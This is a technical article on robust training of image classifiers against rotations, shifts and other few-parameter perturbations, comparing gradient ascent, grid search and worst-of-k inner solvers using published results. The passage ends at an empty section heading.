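# Finding the worst case in robust training when perturbations have a few non-convex parameters

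## The worst-case search inside robust training

Robust training fits a machine-learning model so that it keeps working when its inputs change within limits that its designers set in advance. An ordinary image classifier learns from unaltered photographs, and it may name the wrong object when a photograph is rotated by twenty degrees or shifted by a few pixels, although a person would still recognise the object easily. For each training image, robust training searches for the allowed change that raises the model's error most, then trains the model on the changed image. This search is the hard part, and it often misses the worst case even when only a few numbers describe the change, such as an angle or the position of a camera.

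### Minimizing an average of maxima

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote robust training as two nested optimization problems. They were concerned with changes to individual pixels, but a slightly wider notation covers other changes as well:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L\big(\theta,\, T(x,\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

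Here θ is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. An input is x, its correct label is y, and 𝔼 is the average over the data. The perturbation parameters δ are the few numbers or choices that specify a change to the input, for instance one angle and two shifts. The perturbation set Δ contains all the values of δ that an attack may use. The transform T takes x and δ and produces the changed input. The loss L grows as the model gives less probability to the correct label.

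The expression inside the brackets is the inner maximization. For one input and a fixed model, it searches for the allowed perturbation parameters with the highest loss. Mądry and colleagues point out that this is the problem of attacking a given network. The outer minimization adjusts the weights to reduce the average of these worst losses. Mądry and colleagues trace formulations of this type to the statistician Abraham Wald's work in the 1930s and 1940s. The formulation is attractive because a small inner maximum for an input guarantees that no allowed change to that input can fool the model.

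The order of the two operations matters. In *From adversarial examples to training robust models*, a chapter of an online tutorial by Zico Kolter and Aleksander Mądry, the adversary moves second, with full knowledge of the weights. Each step of the chapter's training loop takes a small batch of examples and searches for a high-loss perturbation of each one. It then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at each perturbed example, averages these gradients over the batch, and moves the weights a short step in the opposite direction. Because this update changes the model slightly, the search has to start again for the next batch.

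### Danskin's theorem

The loop contains a step that needs justifying. The worst angle for an image depends on the weights, and when the weights move, the worst angle may move too. It would be natural to think that the update has to account for this. Danskin's theorem, a result from 1967, shows that it does not. With an exact maximizer in hand, one updates the model as if that perturbation were fixed:

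$$\nabla_\theta \max_{\delta \in \Delta} L\big(\theta, T(x,\delta), y\big) = \nabla_\theta L\big(\theta, T(x,\delta^*), y\big)$$

where δ* is the perturbation with the highest loss. Mądry and colleagues give the intuition: a gradient describes only what happens very close to the present weights, and there the worst-case loss behaves like the loss at δ*. The worst angle may drift a little as the weights change, but the loss is already at its maximum, so the drift adds nothing to first order.

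The theorem requires the loss to vary smoothly with the weights, but not with the perturbation. *A stochastic smoothing framework for nonconvex minEmax problems* (Liu, Khan and colleagues, 2025) studies the general problem of minimizing an average of maxima, where the inner set may be a continuous region or a finite list and no derivative in the inner variable is required. Robust training therefore needs a gradient only for the weights, and any method, including a gradient-free search, can supply the bad perturbation.

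The theorem holds only under certain conditions. Many networks contain units that output zero below a threshold, which puts kinks in the loss. Mądry and colleagues argue that training will practically never land on a kink, while *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) relies on a generalized theorem that permits them. Ties are a harder problem, because if two perturbations share the highest loss, a step that lowers the loss at one can raise it at the other. Mądry and colleagues state a corollary in which any maximizer gives a direction of improvement, but this is guaranteed only when the maximizer is unique. The theorem also doesn't cover perturbations that are only close to the worst, and Liu and colleagues construct a case in which a nearly optimal one gives a badly wrong direction.

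### Pixel-norm balls and parametric sets

Most research on robust training has used a perturbation set called a pixel-norm ball. In the most common version, the attack may change every pixel value independently by at most a small amount ε. A 32-by-32 colour image, the size used in the CIFAR10 dataset, has 3,072 values, so the search runs over 3,072 dimensions. The set is still a simple shape, a cube centred on the original image. The cube is convex, meaning that any blend of two images in it is also in it. If a search step leaves the cube, clipping each value to its allowed range brings it back.

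*Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) allowed rotations of up to 30° either way and shifts of up to about a tenth of the image's size in each direction. The allowed values of these three parameters form a box, which is convex, but the set of images they produce is not. Averaging a photograph rotated by +30° with the same photograph rotated by −30°, pixel by pixel, gives two faint overlapping copies, which no rotation of the original could produce.

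In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, Robey (2024) describes such sets in general terms by writing the changed image as a function of the original and a short list of parameters. He treats the pixel-norm ball as the special case in which the function adds the perturbation to the image. In most other cases, the reachable images form something like a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space of all images. This surface can also extend far from the original. For example, a small rotation moves nearly every edge in a picture, so it can be a large change pixel by pixel, as Engstrom and colleagues note.

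The search depends most on how the loss varies over the set, and it varies differently over the two kinds of set. Mądry and colleagues ran gradient ascent inside pixel-norm balls, repeatedly stepping in the direction that locally raises the loss. For each of several images, they started from 100,000 random points. The runs ended on many peaks that were far apart but nearly equal in height. If this is typical, almost any peak is good enough. They noted that their runs could not rule out an isolated, much higher peak.

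Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss over rotations and shifts and found many low peaks. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, there were fewer peaks but large flat regions, where the gradient doesn't show which way to search. The angles that fooled a classifier often came in separate bands, with harmless angles between them. They suspect that the small number of dimensions is part of the problem. A search stuck on a low peak has few ways off it when it can vary only three numbers. In their tests, gradient ascent did worse than ten random guesses.

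Some transforms have no usable gradient. One of Robey's experiments recoloured the background behind handwritten digits, using three numbers to set the red, green and blue values. His recolouring code was not differentiable, so he left his gradient-based training method out of that comparison and used random sampling.

### Why a search can only understate the worst loss

An inner solver is the algorithm that carries out the inner maximization, in training or in evaluation. If it works by trying allowed perturbations, the highest loss it finds is a lower bound on the worst-case loss, because that loss comes from a member of the perturbation set. For example, if the worst perturbation it finds for an image is a rotation of 12° with a loss of 0.5, the true maximum is at least 0.5 and may be much higher.

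A search that misses the worst case understates the worst-case loss and can overstate robust accuracy, which is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. An attack that fools the model on an image shows that the image does not belong in that share, but a failed attack may have missed a perturbation that works. Measured accuracy therefore counts all the robust images plus any on which the search fell short, so it is an upper bound on robust accuracy. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, distinguish this kind of evaluation from attempts to prove a lower bound. Such proofs usually replace the network with a simpler problem whose maximum is at least as high as the real one.

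A tester who searches badly for the worst case gives the model a better score, and readers can't tell from the score alone that the poor search is the reason.

### One angle, three searches

An invented example shows how the searches go wrong. Take a classifier with two classes and one image, which the attack may rotate by any angle from −30° to +30°. Let the loss be the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. The classifier is then wrong whenever the loss is above ln 2, about 0.69. Suppose the loss runs in straight lines between these points:

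| Angle | −30° | −10° | 15° | 18° | 21° | 30° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The loss has a low, broad peak at −10°, where the classifier is still right but only 55% confident, and a high, narrow peak at 18°, where it gives the correct class a probability of 8%. Three solvers now attack the image.

| Inner solver | Angles it tries | Worst angle found | Loss there | Classifier |
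|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent from 0°, one degree per step | 0° down to −10° | −10° | 0.6 | right |
| Five-point grid | −30°, −15°, 0°, 15°, 30° | −15° | 0.475 | right |
| Three random draws | −22°, 4°, 19° | 19° | 1.7 | wrong |

Gradient ascent starts at a point where the loss is 0.4 and increases to the left, and after ten steps it is at the top of the low peak. It stops there because the loss falls on both sides. A random starting point would not help much, because only starts between 15° and 21°, a tenth of the range, lead to the high peak. Three quarters of the range leads to the low peak, and the other 15%, above 21°, is flat, so a search that starts there never moves.

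The grid misses the high peak because its points are 15° apart and the peak is 6° wide at its base, so the whole peak fits between two neighbouring points. The band where the classifier is wrong is about 4.5° wide, and fifteen evenly spaced angles would have guaranteed a point inside it.

The random draws did best, but they were lucky. The band takes up about 7.5% of the range, so at least one of three draws lands in it about 21% of the time. With ten draws the chance is 54%, and reaching 95% takes 39 draws. The draw at 19° found an error but not the maximum. The error is enough to show that the classifier is not robust on this image, but Danskin's theorem requires an exact maximizer.

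If all 100 images in a test set had this loss curve, the robust accuracy would be zero. Gradient ascent from 0° and the five-point grid would both give an estimate of 100%, and three random draws per image would give about 79% on average.

If the search returns 18°, the training step treats the image at that angle as an ordinary example and pushes the high peak down. If it returns −10°, the step pushes down a peak that was causing no errors, and the model may well still make the mistake at 18°.

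### Families of solvers and the cost of a query

The cases in later sections use several kinds of inner solver. First-order attacks use gradient ascent, so they need a derivative through both the model and the transform. Grid search tries every point of a regular lattice of parameters. Worst-of-k draws k random settings and keeps the one with the highest loss; Engstrom and colleagues describe it as falling between a single random change and a grid search, and approaching the grid search as k grows. Evolutionary search samples a group of candidates, keeps the best and samples again near them. Bayesian optimization chooses each new setting using a fast statistical model fitted to past results. Amortized search trains a network or a shared distribution to propose bad cases, which avoids a new search for each input. Engineers use several of the same methods for falsification, the search for a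 simulated scenario in which a system breaks its safety requirement.

The query is the usual unit for comparing how much computation these methods use. A query is one evaluation of the model, or one run of a simulator, at one setting of the parameters. Grid search and worst-of-k use only queries, so they work even when the attacker can see only the model's outputs. A gradient step takes more computation than a query because it also requires a backward pass through the network to compute the derivative. The search budget is the number of queries and gradient steps a solver may use per input.

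If one parameter needs 15 grid points, three parameters at the same spacing need 15 × 15 × 15, or 3,375. Evaluating a finished model requires searching this grid once for each test image, whereas training requires searching it for every image on every pass through the data. Engstrom and colleagues estimated that a full grid search inside training would multiply the training time by roughly the size of the grid, which can easily be 100 or 1,000. With a simulator, where one query may be an entire simulated drive, even a few hundred queries can be a lot.

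## Rotations and translations: gradient ascent, grid search and random sampling compared

Engstrom and colleagues (ICML 2019) found a result close to the invented rotation example in real tests. They ran gradient ascent, grid search and random sampling against the same image classifiers under the same limits. For one classifier, accuracy was 63% under gradient ascent and 3% under grid search.

### The transform and its limits

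The attack has three perturbation parameters: an angle φ, a horizontal shift δu and a vertical shift δv. It rotates the image about its centre and then shifts it. A pixel at position (u, v), measured from the centre, moves to

$$\begin{bmatrix} u' \\ v' \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} \cos\varphi & -\sin\varphi \\ \sin\varphi & \cos\varphi \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} u \\ v \end{bmatrix} + \begin{bmatrix} \delta u \\ \delta v \end{bmatrix}$$

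For example, a rotation of 30° with a horizontal shift of 3 pixels takes the point (10, 0) to (11.66, 5), which falls between two pixels. Bilinear interpolation therefore gives each pixel of the new image a weighted average of the four nearest pixels of the old one, with closer pixels weighted more heavily. A small change in the angle changes these weights only slightly, so the brightness of each new pixel has a derivative with respect to the angle and the shifts. The chain rule then gives the gradient of the loss with respect to these three parameters, so gradient ascent can be used here, unlike in Robey's recolouring experiment.

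Engstrom and colleagues limited rotations to 30° and shifts to about a tenth of the image size. The shift limit is 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR10, whose images are 28 and 32 pixels wide, and 24 pixels on ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes that they used at a width of 299 pixels. They filled the empty corners with black.

### Three attacks on the same images

The gradient attack starts from a random setting of the three parameters and takes 200 steps in the direction that increases the loss. Each step is a hundredth of the parameter range, so 200 steps are enough to cross the range twice. If a step takes a parameter past its limit, the attack moves it back to the limit, which is why the method is called projected gradient ascent.

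The grid search tries all 775 combinations of 5 horizontal shifts, 5 vertical shifts and 31 angles. The angles are 2° apart, and the shifts are 1.5 pixels apart on the two small datasets and 12 pixels apart on ImageNet. The third attack is worst-of-k with ten draws, or worst-of-10.

The table gives the accuracy of models with standard training. It also includes a single random transform per image, for comparison.

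| Dataset | Unchanged images | One random transform | Gradient ascent | Worst-of-10 | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.31% | 94.23% | 79.84% | 73.32% | 26.02% |
| CIFAR10 | 92.62% | 60.93% | 62.69% | 20.13% | 2.80% |
| ImageNet | 75.96% | 63.39% | 63.12% | 47.83% | 31.42% |

Trying ten random transforms lowered accuracy more than 200 steps of gradient ascent on every dataset, although a gradient step takes more compute than a query. The gradient attack starts from a random transform, and on CIFAR10 and ImageNet the 200 steps added almost nothing: the attack lowered accuracy about as much as a single random transform does. The steps helped only on MNIST. The grid search accuracies are also upper bounds on worst-case accuracy, and a finer grid might lower them.

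Much of the drop in accuracy comes from combining rotations with shifts. On CIFAR10, accuracy under grid search was 66.17% with shifts only, 24.71% with rotations only, and 2.80% with both. So about 22% of the test images were classified correctly under every rotation on the grid but misclassified once the attack could also shift them.

Models fail on rotated and shifted images even when no part of the image leaves the frame. Engstrom and colleagues placed the images on a larger black canvas, so that nothing was cropped, and trained models on these padded images. Grid accuracy was still only 6.55% on CIFAR10 and 15.38% on ImageNet. Training against pixel-norm attacks didn't help either. An MNIST model trained this way had a grid accuracy of 1.20%, compared with 26.02% for the standard model.

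### Why gradient ascent stops early

The loss plots by Engstrom and colleagues have low peaks and flat regions, which explain why gradient ascent did so badly. The gradient is correct at every point, but on a low peak it doesn't show that the loss is higher ten degrees away.

The separate bands of fooling angles also hinder gradient ascent, which may have to cross a stretch of harmless angles to reach one. Random draws don't have this problem, because each draw is independent of the last. Most images had only a few fooling settings on the grid, but for a significant fraction of images, at least 20% of the settings worked. For those images, ten random draws will usually include at least one fooling setting.

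The comparison is somewhat unfair to gradient ascent, because the attack as described makes one long climb from one starting point. The same 200 steps could be split into 20 climbs of ten steps each. An attack could also draw ten random settings, climb from the worst of them and keep the highest loss it met, so it would never do worse than worst-of-10 on the same draws. The results therefore show that a single long climb is a poor use of the search budget, but not that gradients are useless for refining a setting found by another method.

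### An attack that raised the score

In one ImageNet experiment, the gradient attack surprisingly seemed to raise a model's accuracy slightly, from 65.96% on unchanged images to 66.05%. Engstrom and colleagues had trained the model on randomly rotated and shifted images, a form of data augmentation.

This is probably because the model was trained almost entirely on rotated and shifted images, many with black corners, so an upright image without them was unusual for it. Its accuracy averaged 68.60% on randomly transformed images, higher than on unchanged ones. The gradient attack starts from a random transformation, and its 200 steps lowered accuracy from that average by about two and a half points, to just above the accuracy on unchanged images.

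Robust accuracy can't be higher than accuracy on unchanged images, because an angle of zero with no shift is one of the allowed perturbations. The figure of 66.05% is a valid upper bound, but accuracy with no attack gives a lower one. To fix this, an attack should always include the unchanged image among its candidates, which takes one query per image, and count the image as a failure if the model gets it wrong. The grid already includes the unchanged image, since an odd number of evenly spaced values includes zero. Worst-of-k is sure to include it only if the tester adds it by hand.

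The gap between the attacks was again large for this model. Worst-of-10 reduced accuracy to 50.62%, and grid search reduced it to 32.90%. Someone who ran only the gradient attack would have concluded that augmentation had made the model completely robust to rotations and translations.

### Training on the worst of ten

Grid search took too much computation to run inside training, so Engstrom and colleagues used worst-of-10 as the inner solver. For each image, they drew ten random transforms and trained on the one with the highest loss. Ordinary augmentation trains on one random transform, whatever its loss.

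| Dataset | Training | Unchanged images | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | Standard | 92.62% | 2.80% |
| CIFAR10 | Random augmentation | 90.02% | 58.90% |
| CIFAR10 | Worst-of-10 | 91.34% | 69.17% |
| ImageNet | Standard | 75.96% | 31.42% |
| ImageNet | Random augmentation | 65.96% | 32.90% |
| ImageNet | Worst-of-10 | 76.14% | 52.76% |

On CIFAR10, random augmentation produced most of the improvement, and worst-of-10 training added about ten points. On ImageNet, augmentation raised accuracy under grid search by only a point and a half and lowered accuracy on unchanged images by ten points. Worst-of-10 training raised grid-search accuracy by more than 21 points without lowering accuracy on unchanged images. On MNIST, augmentation alone reached 95.79% under grid search, which left little room for improvement, and worst-of-10 training reached 97.32%.

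Training this way took roughly six times as long as standard training, because each image needs ten forward passes through the network and one backward pass instead of one of each. Engstrom and colleagues expected a more reliable search to improve the results further, but noted that more draws per image quickly require too much computation.

They also trained on a wider range than the attack could use, with rotations of up to 40° and shifts of about 13%. Combined with worst-of-10 training, the wider range raised accuracy against grid search to 71.15% on CIFAR10 but lowered it to 50.23% on ImageNet.

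Robustness also depended partly on how the transform filled the corners it left empty, which a search over angles and shifts alone would not have revealed. On CIFAR10, an augmented model trained with black corners scored 59.87% on a grid with black corners, but only 40.55% when the attack filled the corners with mirrored image content. Alternating between the two fillings during training gave 56.95% with black corners and 52.60% with mirrored ones.

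A further defence works at test time and needs no retraining. The classifier labels several copies of the input image, each randomly rotated by up to 15° and shifted by up to 5%, and returns the most common label. This should help when an attacker has found only a narrow range of bad angles, because small random rotations will often move the image out of it. Combined with worst-of-10 training, voting raised the best accuracy under grid search to 81.52% on CIFAR10 and 56.45% on ImageNet. Voting is less useful for models that already classify rotated images poorly. It lowered the standard CIFAR10 model's accuracy on unchanged images by 12 points, and the standard MNIST model's accuracy under grid search from 26.02% to 18.80%.

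### Manitest and ManiFool

By Engstrom and colleagues' account, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Manitest*, were the first to observe that small rotations and shifts fool neural networks on MNIST and CIFAR10. They set no limits on the transform. Instead, they looked for the smallest transform that changes the classifier's label:

$$\Delta(I; f) = \min_{\tau}\; \frac{d(e, \tau)}{\lVert I \rVert} \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(I_\tau) \neq f(I)$$

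Here I is the image, f is the classifier, τ is a transform and e is the identity transform. The distance d has to put degrees and pixels on one scale. Fawzi and Frossard define it as the length of the shortest path from the original image to the transformed one that passes only through transformed versions of the original. Dividing by the norm of the image, ‖I‖, makes scores comparable between images. A higher score means the classifier withstands larger transforms.

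To find the minimum, Manitest lays a grid over the parameters, with steps of 9° for rotation and half a pixel for shifts. It checks grid points in order of distance from the unchanged image and stops at the first one where the label changes, so it never examines settings further away than the answer. The amount of computation still grows exponentially with the number of parameters. The scores measure something that ordinary accuracy doesn't. Two MNIST classifiers with nearly equal test errors, 0.7% and 0.8%, scored 1.7 and 2.1 for shifts.

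Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2017), in *Geometric robustness of deep networks*, used gradients instead of a grid search. Their algorithm, ManiFool, computes the direction in pixel space that most reduces the gap between the classifier's score for its current label and its score for a rival label. It keeps only the part of that direction that a small rotation, shift or rescaling can produce, applies that transform, and repeats until the label changes. It does this for several rival labels and returns the smallest successful transform.

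On 1,000 MNIST images with rotation and shifts, ManiFool gave an average score of 1.40 in 3.6 seconds per image, and Manitest gave 1.33 in 23.9 seconds. For shifts alone, the scores were 1.68 and 1.54, and the two methods took almost the same time. ManiFool's scores were always higher, by 1% to 9%. Both methods search for the smallest transform that fools the model, so the higher scores mean that ManiFool stopped at larger transforms than necessary and overstated the model's robustness.

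The differences between ManiFool and Manitest can't be compared directly with the 54-point gap between gradient ascent and the grid on MNIST, though they look small beside it. Overshooting slightly on many images barely changes an average distance, whereas accuracy within fixed limits changes with every image on which the search misses all the fooling transforms inside those limits. ManiFool also uses momentum, an adjustable step size and several rival labels as targets. Kanbak and colleagues checked it against Manitest only on MNIST, because Manitest was too slow for larger networks. Engstrom and colleagues doubted how closely ManiFool approximates an exhaustive search, because the loss has so many separate peaks.

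Kanbak and colleagues also used ManiFool's transforms for training. One extra pass over CIFAR10 with these transforms raised a network's score from 1.13 to 1.78, while random transforms of similar size raised it to 1.55. Engstrom and colleagues judged this less effective than their worst-of-10 training, which they attributed to gradient methods having difficulty with this kind of loss.

### Newer models under shifts

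The networks in these studies are old, and many later ones have trained on far more images. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) tested several of these later networks on shifts that imitate a slight turn of the camera, where a strip of the scene leaves on one side and a new strip enters on the other. They measured how often the predicted label stayed the same, whether or not it was correct, under a random shift and under the worst shift for each image.

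For shifts of nine pixels, DINOv2, which was trained on a very large collection of unlabelled images, kept its label 95.87% of the time under a random shift and 84.16% under the worst one. Under the worst shift, ResNet-50, the network type that Engstrom and colleagues had used on ImageNet, kept its label on 69.78% of images, and OpenCLIP, which was trained on about two billion captioned images, did so on 65.25%. More data evidently helped some models more than others, and random shifts overstated the robustness of all of them.

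*Alias-Free ViT* (Michaeli and Soudry, 2025) measured accuracy under every cyclic shift of up to six whole pixels in each direction, where pixels that leave one side of the image reappear on the other. There are only 13 × 13 = 169 such shifts, so trying all of them gives the exact robust accuracy for this perturbation set. The accuracy of XCiT-Small, a transformer image classifier, fell from 82.0% on unchanged ImageNet images to 70.9%, and that of the smaller XCiT-Nano fell from 70.4% to 50.9%.

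They then compared two redesigned versions of XCiT-Small. One uses a sampling method that makes the output identical under any whole-pixel cyclic shift, and it scored 81.3% both with and without the whole-pixel attack. On a grid with half-pixel steps, it dropped to 78.2%. The whole-pixel search had tried every shift in its set, but the model's design guarantees the same output for all of them. The other version filters out the fine detail that causes errors when a network shrinks its internal images. It scored 81.8% without the attack, 81.3% on the whole-pixel grid and 81.1% on the half-pixel grid. It also did best on more realistic shifts, ahead of the widely used ViT, Swin and CvT models. This version needs no inner maximization in training, but it took 487 hours to train, against 69 for the original, which is a larger increase than the sixfold one from worst-of-10 training.

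### Newer models under rotation

Tests of newer models under rotation mostly use a few fixed angles. *Rotation Equivariant Mamba for Vision Tasks* (2026) trained a VMamba classifier with random rotations through the full circle. Its accuracy on upright images from a 100-class version of ImageNet fell from 87.96% to 86.50%, much less than the ten-point loss in Engstrom and colleagues' ImageNet experiment. Its accuracy still varied between 85.00% and 86.50% across the four right-angle orientations. *What DINO saw* (2026) used a simple classifier on DINOv2's features to label the regions of an image. The overlap between the labeled and correct regions fell from 0.762 to 0.456 after a quarter turn, but barely changed after a cyclic shift.

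*Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (Qiu, Meurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that handle both images and text can tell if one image is a rotated copy of another. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 recognised 99% of the rotated photographs, 85% of the rotated sketches and 70% of the rotated handwritten characters. This is harder than naming an object, since a model may name a rotated letter correctly and still fail to match it with the upright one. None of these three tests searched for the worst angle for each image, so they don't show how many images a model gets right at every angle.

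*Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (Theau and Ducoffe, 2026), from Airbus, searches for the worst camera angle for a system that estimates an aircraft's position from an image during landing. A neural network, YOLOv8-Pose, locates the four corners of the runway, and a geometric solver calculates the position from them. The attack could roll the camera by up to 30° either way and, in some tests, also change the contrast. A position error of more than 1,000 metres counted as a failure. On 100 images, a gradient attack with automatic step sizes often did worse than random sampling, as Engstrom and colleagues had found for classifiers. A global search that repeatedly divides up the range of angles did better, and it ruled out more than 80% of the search space within ten rounds.

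Theau and Ducoffe blame the many peaks in the loss, but the solver used in their gradient attack was also a handicap. The usual geometric solver has no gradient, so they replaced it with a differentiable one during the attack. They argue that the replacement is faithful because the two solvers had similar median errors on 1,000 images, 201 and 238 metres. But the replacement's average error was 58.6% of the true distance, against a median of 6.8%, so it was far off on some images. An attack looks for such extreme cases, where the replacement's gradient may be a poor guide to the real system.

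## Training on the worst of k random transformations

Engstrom and colleagues trained with the worst-of-k solver, and a short calculation gives the chance that its k random draws all miss a bad setting.

### The training loop

One training step works like this:

1. Take a batch of images and their labels.
2. For each image, draw k settings of the perturbation parameters at random from the perturbation set.
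3. Apply the k transforms and run the k changed images forward through the network to get k losses.
4. Keep the changed image with the highest loss and discard the rest.
5. Run one backward pass on that image, average the gradients over the batch and update the weights.

The loop finds the exact maximum loss over its k random draws, so Danskin's theorem applies to that maximum unless draws tie for it. However, the loop minimizes the expected value of this maximum, which is lower than the worst-case loss over the whole set of transformations.

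### How often k draws miss a failure

Suppose that a fraction p of the perturbation set fools the model on a certain image. One random draw misses this region with probability 1 − p. The draws are independent, so all k of them miss it with probability (1 − p)^k, and the chance that at least one draw fools the model is

$$P(\text{found}) = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

If each random transformation has probability p of landing in a given region of the parameter space, the probability that at least one of k independent draws lands there is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With p = 5% and k = 10, this is about 40%. To find the region with 95% probability, k must be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), which is roughly 3/p when p is small.

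| Share of settings that fool the model | Chance that 10 draws find one | Draws needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | 14 |
| 5% | 40% | 59 |
| 1% | 10% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 2,995 |

The number of parameters doesn't appear in the formula, but it affects p. If a model fails only when every parameter lies in a particular tenth of its range, p is 1 in 10 with one parameter, 1 in 1,000 with three and 1 in 1,000,000 with six.

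When k is small, training in effect reduces a high quantile of the loss instead of its maximum. The probability that all k draws fall in the lowest fraction u of an image's losses is u^k. For k = 10, the largest loss drawn is therefore below the 93.3rd percentile half the time. It is among the highest tenth of the image's losses 65% of the time, but among the highest hundredth only 10% of the time.

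Training uses each image many times with fresh draws, which helps somewhat. Over 100 passes through the data, ten draws per pass would land in a 1% region on about ten passes, and in a 0.1% region on about one. Between those passes, the model trains on other settings and its weights keep changing, so a single correction may not last.

### Penalizing changed predictions

In *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019) asked whether a different training objective could get better results from the same ten draws. They kept Engstrom and colleagues' limits and grid. They trained a ResNet-32 network on CIFAR10 and on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, and averaged five runs of each method.

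Their addition was a regularizer, an extra term in the loss that penalizes the model when a transform changes its prediction:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L(\theta, x, y) + \lambda \max_{\delta \in \Delta} D\big(f_\theta(T(x,\delta)),\, f_\theta(x)\big)\Big]$$

f is the model's output, D measures how far apart two outputs are, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. One choice for D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two lists of class probabilities and is zero when they match. Another is the squared distance between the raw scores that the network turns into probabilities. With either choice, worst-of-k picks the draw that changes the prediction most, without using the label. The first term can use the unchanged image, as written here, or a transformed one, as in the regularized rows below.

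| Training | CIFAR10, unchanged | CIFAR10, grid | SVHN, unchanged | SVHN, grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.11% | 9.52% | 95.48% | 18.85% |
| Random rotations and shifts | 89.93% | 58.29% | 93.97% | 82.60% |
| Worst-of-10 | 91.76% | 71.17% | 96.03% | 90.35% |
| Worst-of-10 with KL | 90.41% | 77.47% | 96.13% | 92.71% |
| Worst-of-10 with squared distance | 90.53% | 77.06% | 96.53% | 92.55% |

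The KL regularizer removed about 22% of the remaining grid errors on CIFAR10 and 24% on SVHN. It also did better than G-ResNet44, a network with the symmetries of right-angle rotations, shifts and reflections built into its layers. G-ResNet44 reached a grid accuracy of 71.64% on CIFAR10 after training with random rotations.

Yang and colleagues then varied k on CIFAR10, using the KL regularizer and the ordinary loss on unchanged images. Grid accuracy was 73.40% with one draw, 77.34% with ten and 77.52% with twenty. The last increase is about the size of the standard errors, yet going from ten draws to twenty took about three times as much training time. (Counting forward and backward passes alone would predict less than a doubling.)

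This plateau can occur even when ten draws miss many failures, because going from ten draws to twenty only moves the typical worst draw from the 93rd percentile of the loss to the 97th. Twenty draws are almost as likely as ten to miss a failure that covers 0.1% of the set.

One random draw with the regularizer also beat plain worst-of-10, by 73.40% to 71.17%, so part of the improvement comes from the objective rather than the search. The comparison favours the regularized methods, though, because Yang and colleagues chose λ by grid accuracy on the test set, and plain worst-of-10 has no λ to tune. They report that regularized training did better over a wide range of λ, so the ranking is probably right, but the reported gains are probably slightly too large.

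Gradient ascent is a weak attack on rotations but is still useful in training, so training examples evidently don't have to be the worst case to help. With the same KL regularizer, training with five gradient steps from a random start gave a grid accuracy of 78.89%, slightly higher than training on the worst of ten or twenty random draws.

### When robustness costs no accuracy

Yang and colleagues prove that robust training against rotations, shifts and similar transformations need not lower accuracy on unchanged inputs, though robust training often does. They sort images into transformation sets. Each set contains the versions of one image that occur in the data, and every image belongs to exactly one set.

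The theorem mainly assumes that, within a set, the label does not depend on the version of the image. It also assumes that the available models include every function that gives the same output throughout each set. Under these assumptions, any model that minimizes the worst-case loss also minimizes the ordinary loss.

The proof compares models whose output is constant on each set with models whose output varies. When the output is constant, no transform can change it, so the worst-case loss equals the ordinary loss. A model whose output varies within a set can be replaced by one that gives the best of those outputs throughout the set. This doesn't raise the ordinary loss, because every version has the same label. Some model that is constant on each set therefore reaches the lowest possible ordinary loss. Its worst-case loss is equally low, so a model that minimizes the worst-case loss does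 at least as well on both measures.

The main assumption is that perturbations don't change an image's label. This holds for house numbers tilted by 30°, but fails if the rotations are large enough to turn a 6 into a 9. It can also fail for pixel-norm balls, because the same image may lie within the allowed distance of two images with different labels.

The theorem describes the best possible model given unlimited data, so real training can still lose accuracy. On unchanged CIFAR10 images, worst-of-10 with the KL regularizer scored 1.7 points below standard training. On unchanged SVHN images, it scored 0.65 points above, which Yang and colleagues connect to the varied orientations already in that dataset.

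### Using the worst draw to improve ordinary accuracy

Gong, Ren and colleagues (2020) used the same loop in *MaxUp*, but to improve accuracy on unchanged images. They treated the weakness of random search as an advantage, because stronger searches make models more robust but often reduce accuracy on those images.

They analysed the case where the m copies of an image differ from it by small normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. The expected highest loss is then

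$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{i \le m} L(x'_i)\Big] = L(x) + c_{m,\sigma}\,\lVert \nabla_x L(x) \rVert_2 + O(\sigma^2)$$

The second term penalizes a steep loss around the image. Averaging over the copies removes it, because to first order the noise is as likely to lower the loss as to raise it. The term's weight, c, is σ times the expected largest of m standard normal draws, which is about 1.03 for four draws, 1.54 for ten, 1.87 for twenty and 2.51 for a hundred. Because c grows only with the square root of log m, each further draw adds less than the one before, even where the loss is nearly linear and has no separate peaks.

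On ImageNet, Gong and colleagues used m = 4 with CutMix, which pastes patches of one training image into another and mixes their labels in proportion. Accuracy rose from 78.6% to 78.9% for ResNet-50 and from 85.57% to 85.80% for the much larger Fix-EfficientNet-B8. The gains are small but need only a few extra forward passes. *Reweighting Augmented Samples by Minimizing the Maximal Expected Loss* (2021) describes a softer variant that keeps all the copies and weights them by a worst-case formula.

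If the perturbation set is a short list, the training loop can solve the inner maximization exactly by checking every entry. *MANTIS* (2026), a method for training fake-news detectors, prepares six rewritten versions of each news item in advance. It trains on the version with the highest loss and adds the loss on the original to preserve accuracy on unmodified news. The maximization does not cover rewrites outside these six.

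### Six parameters instead of three

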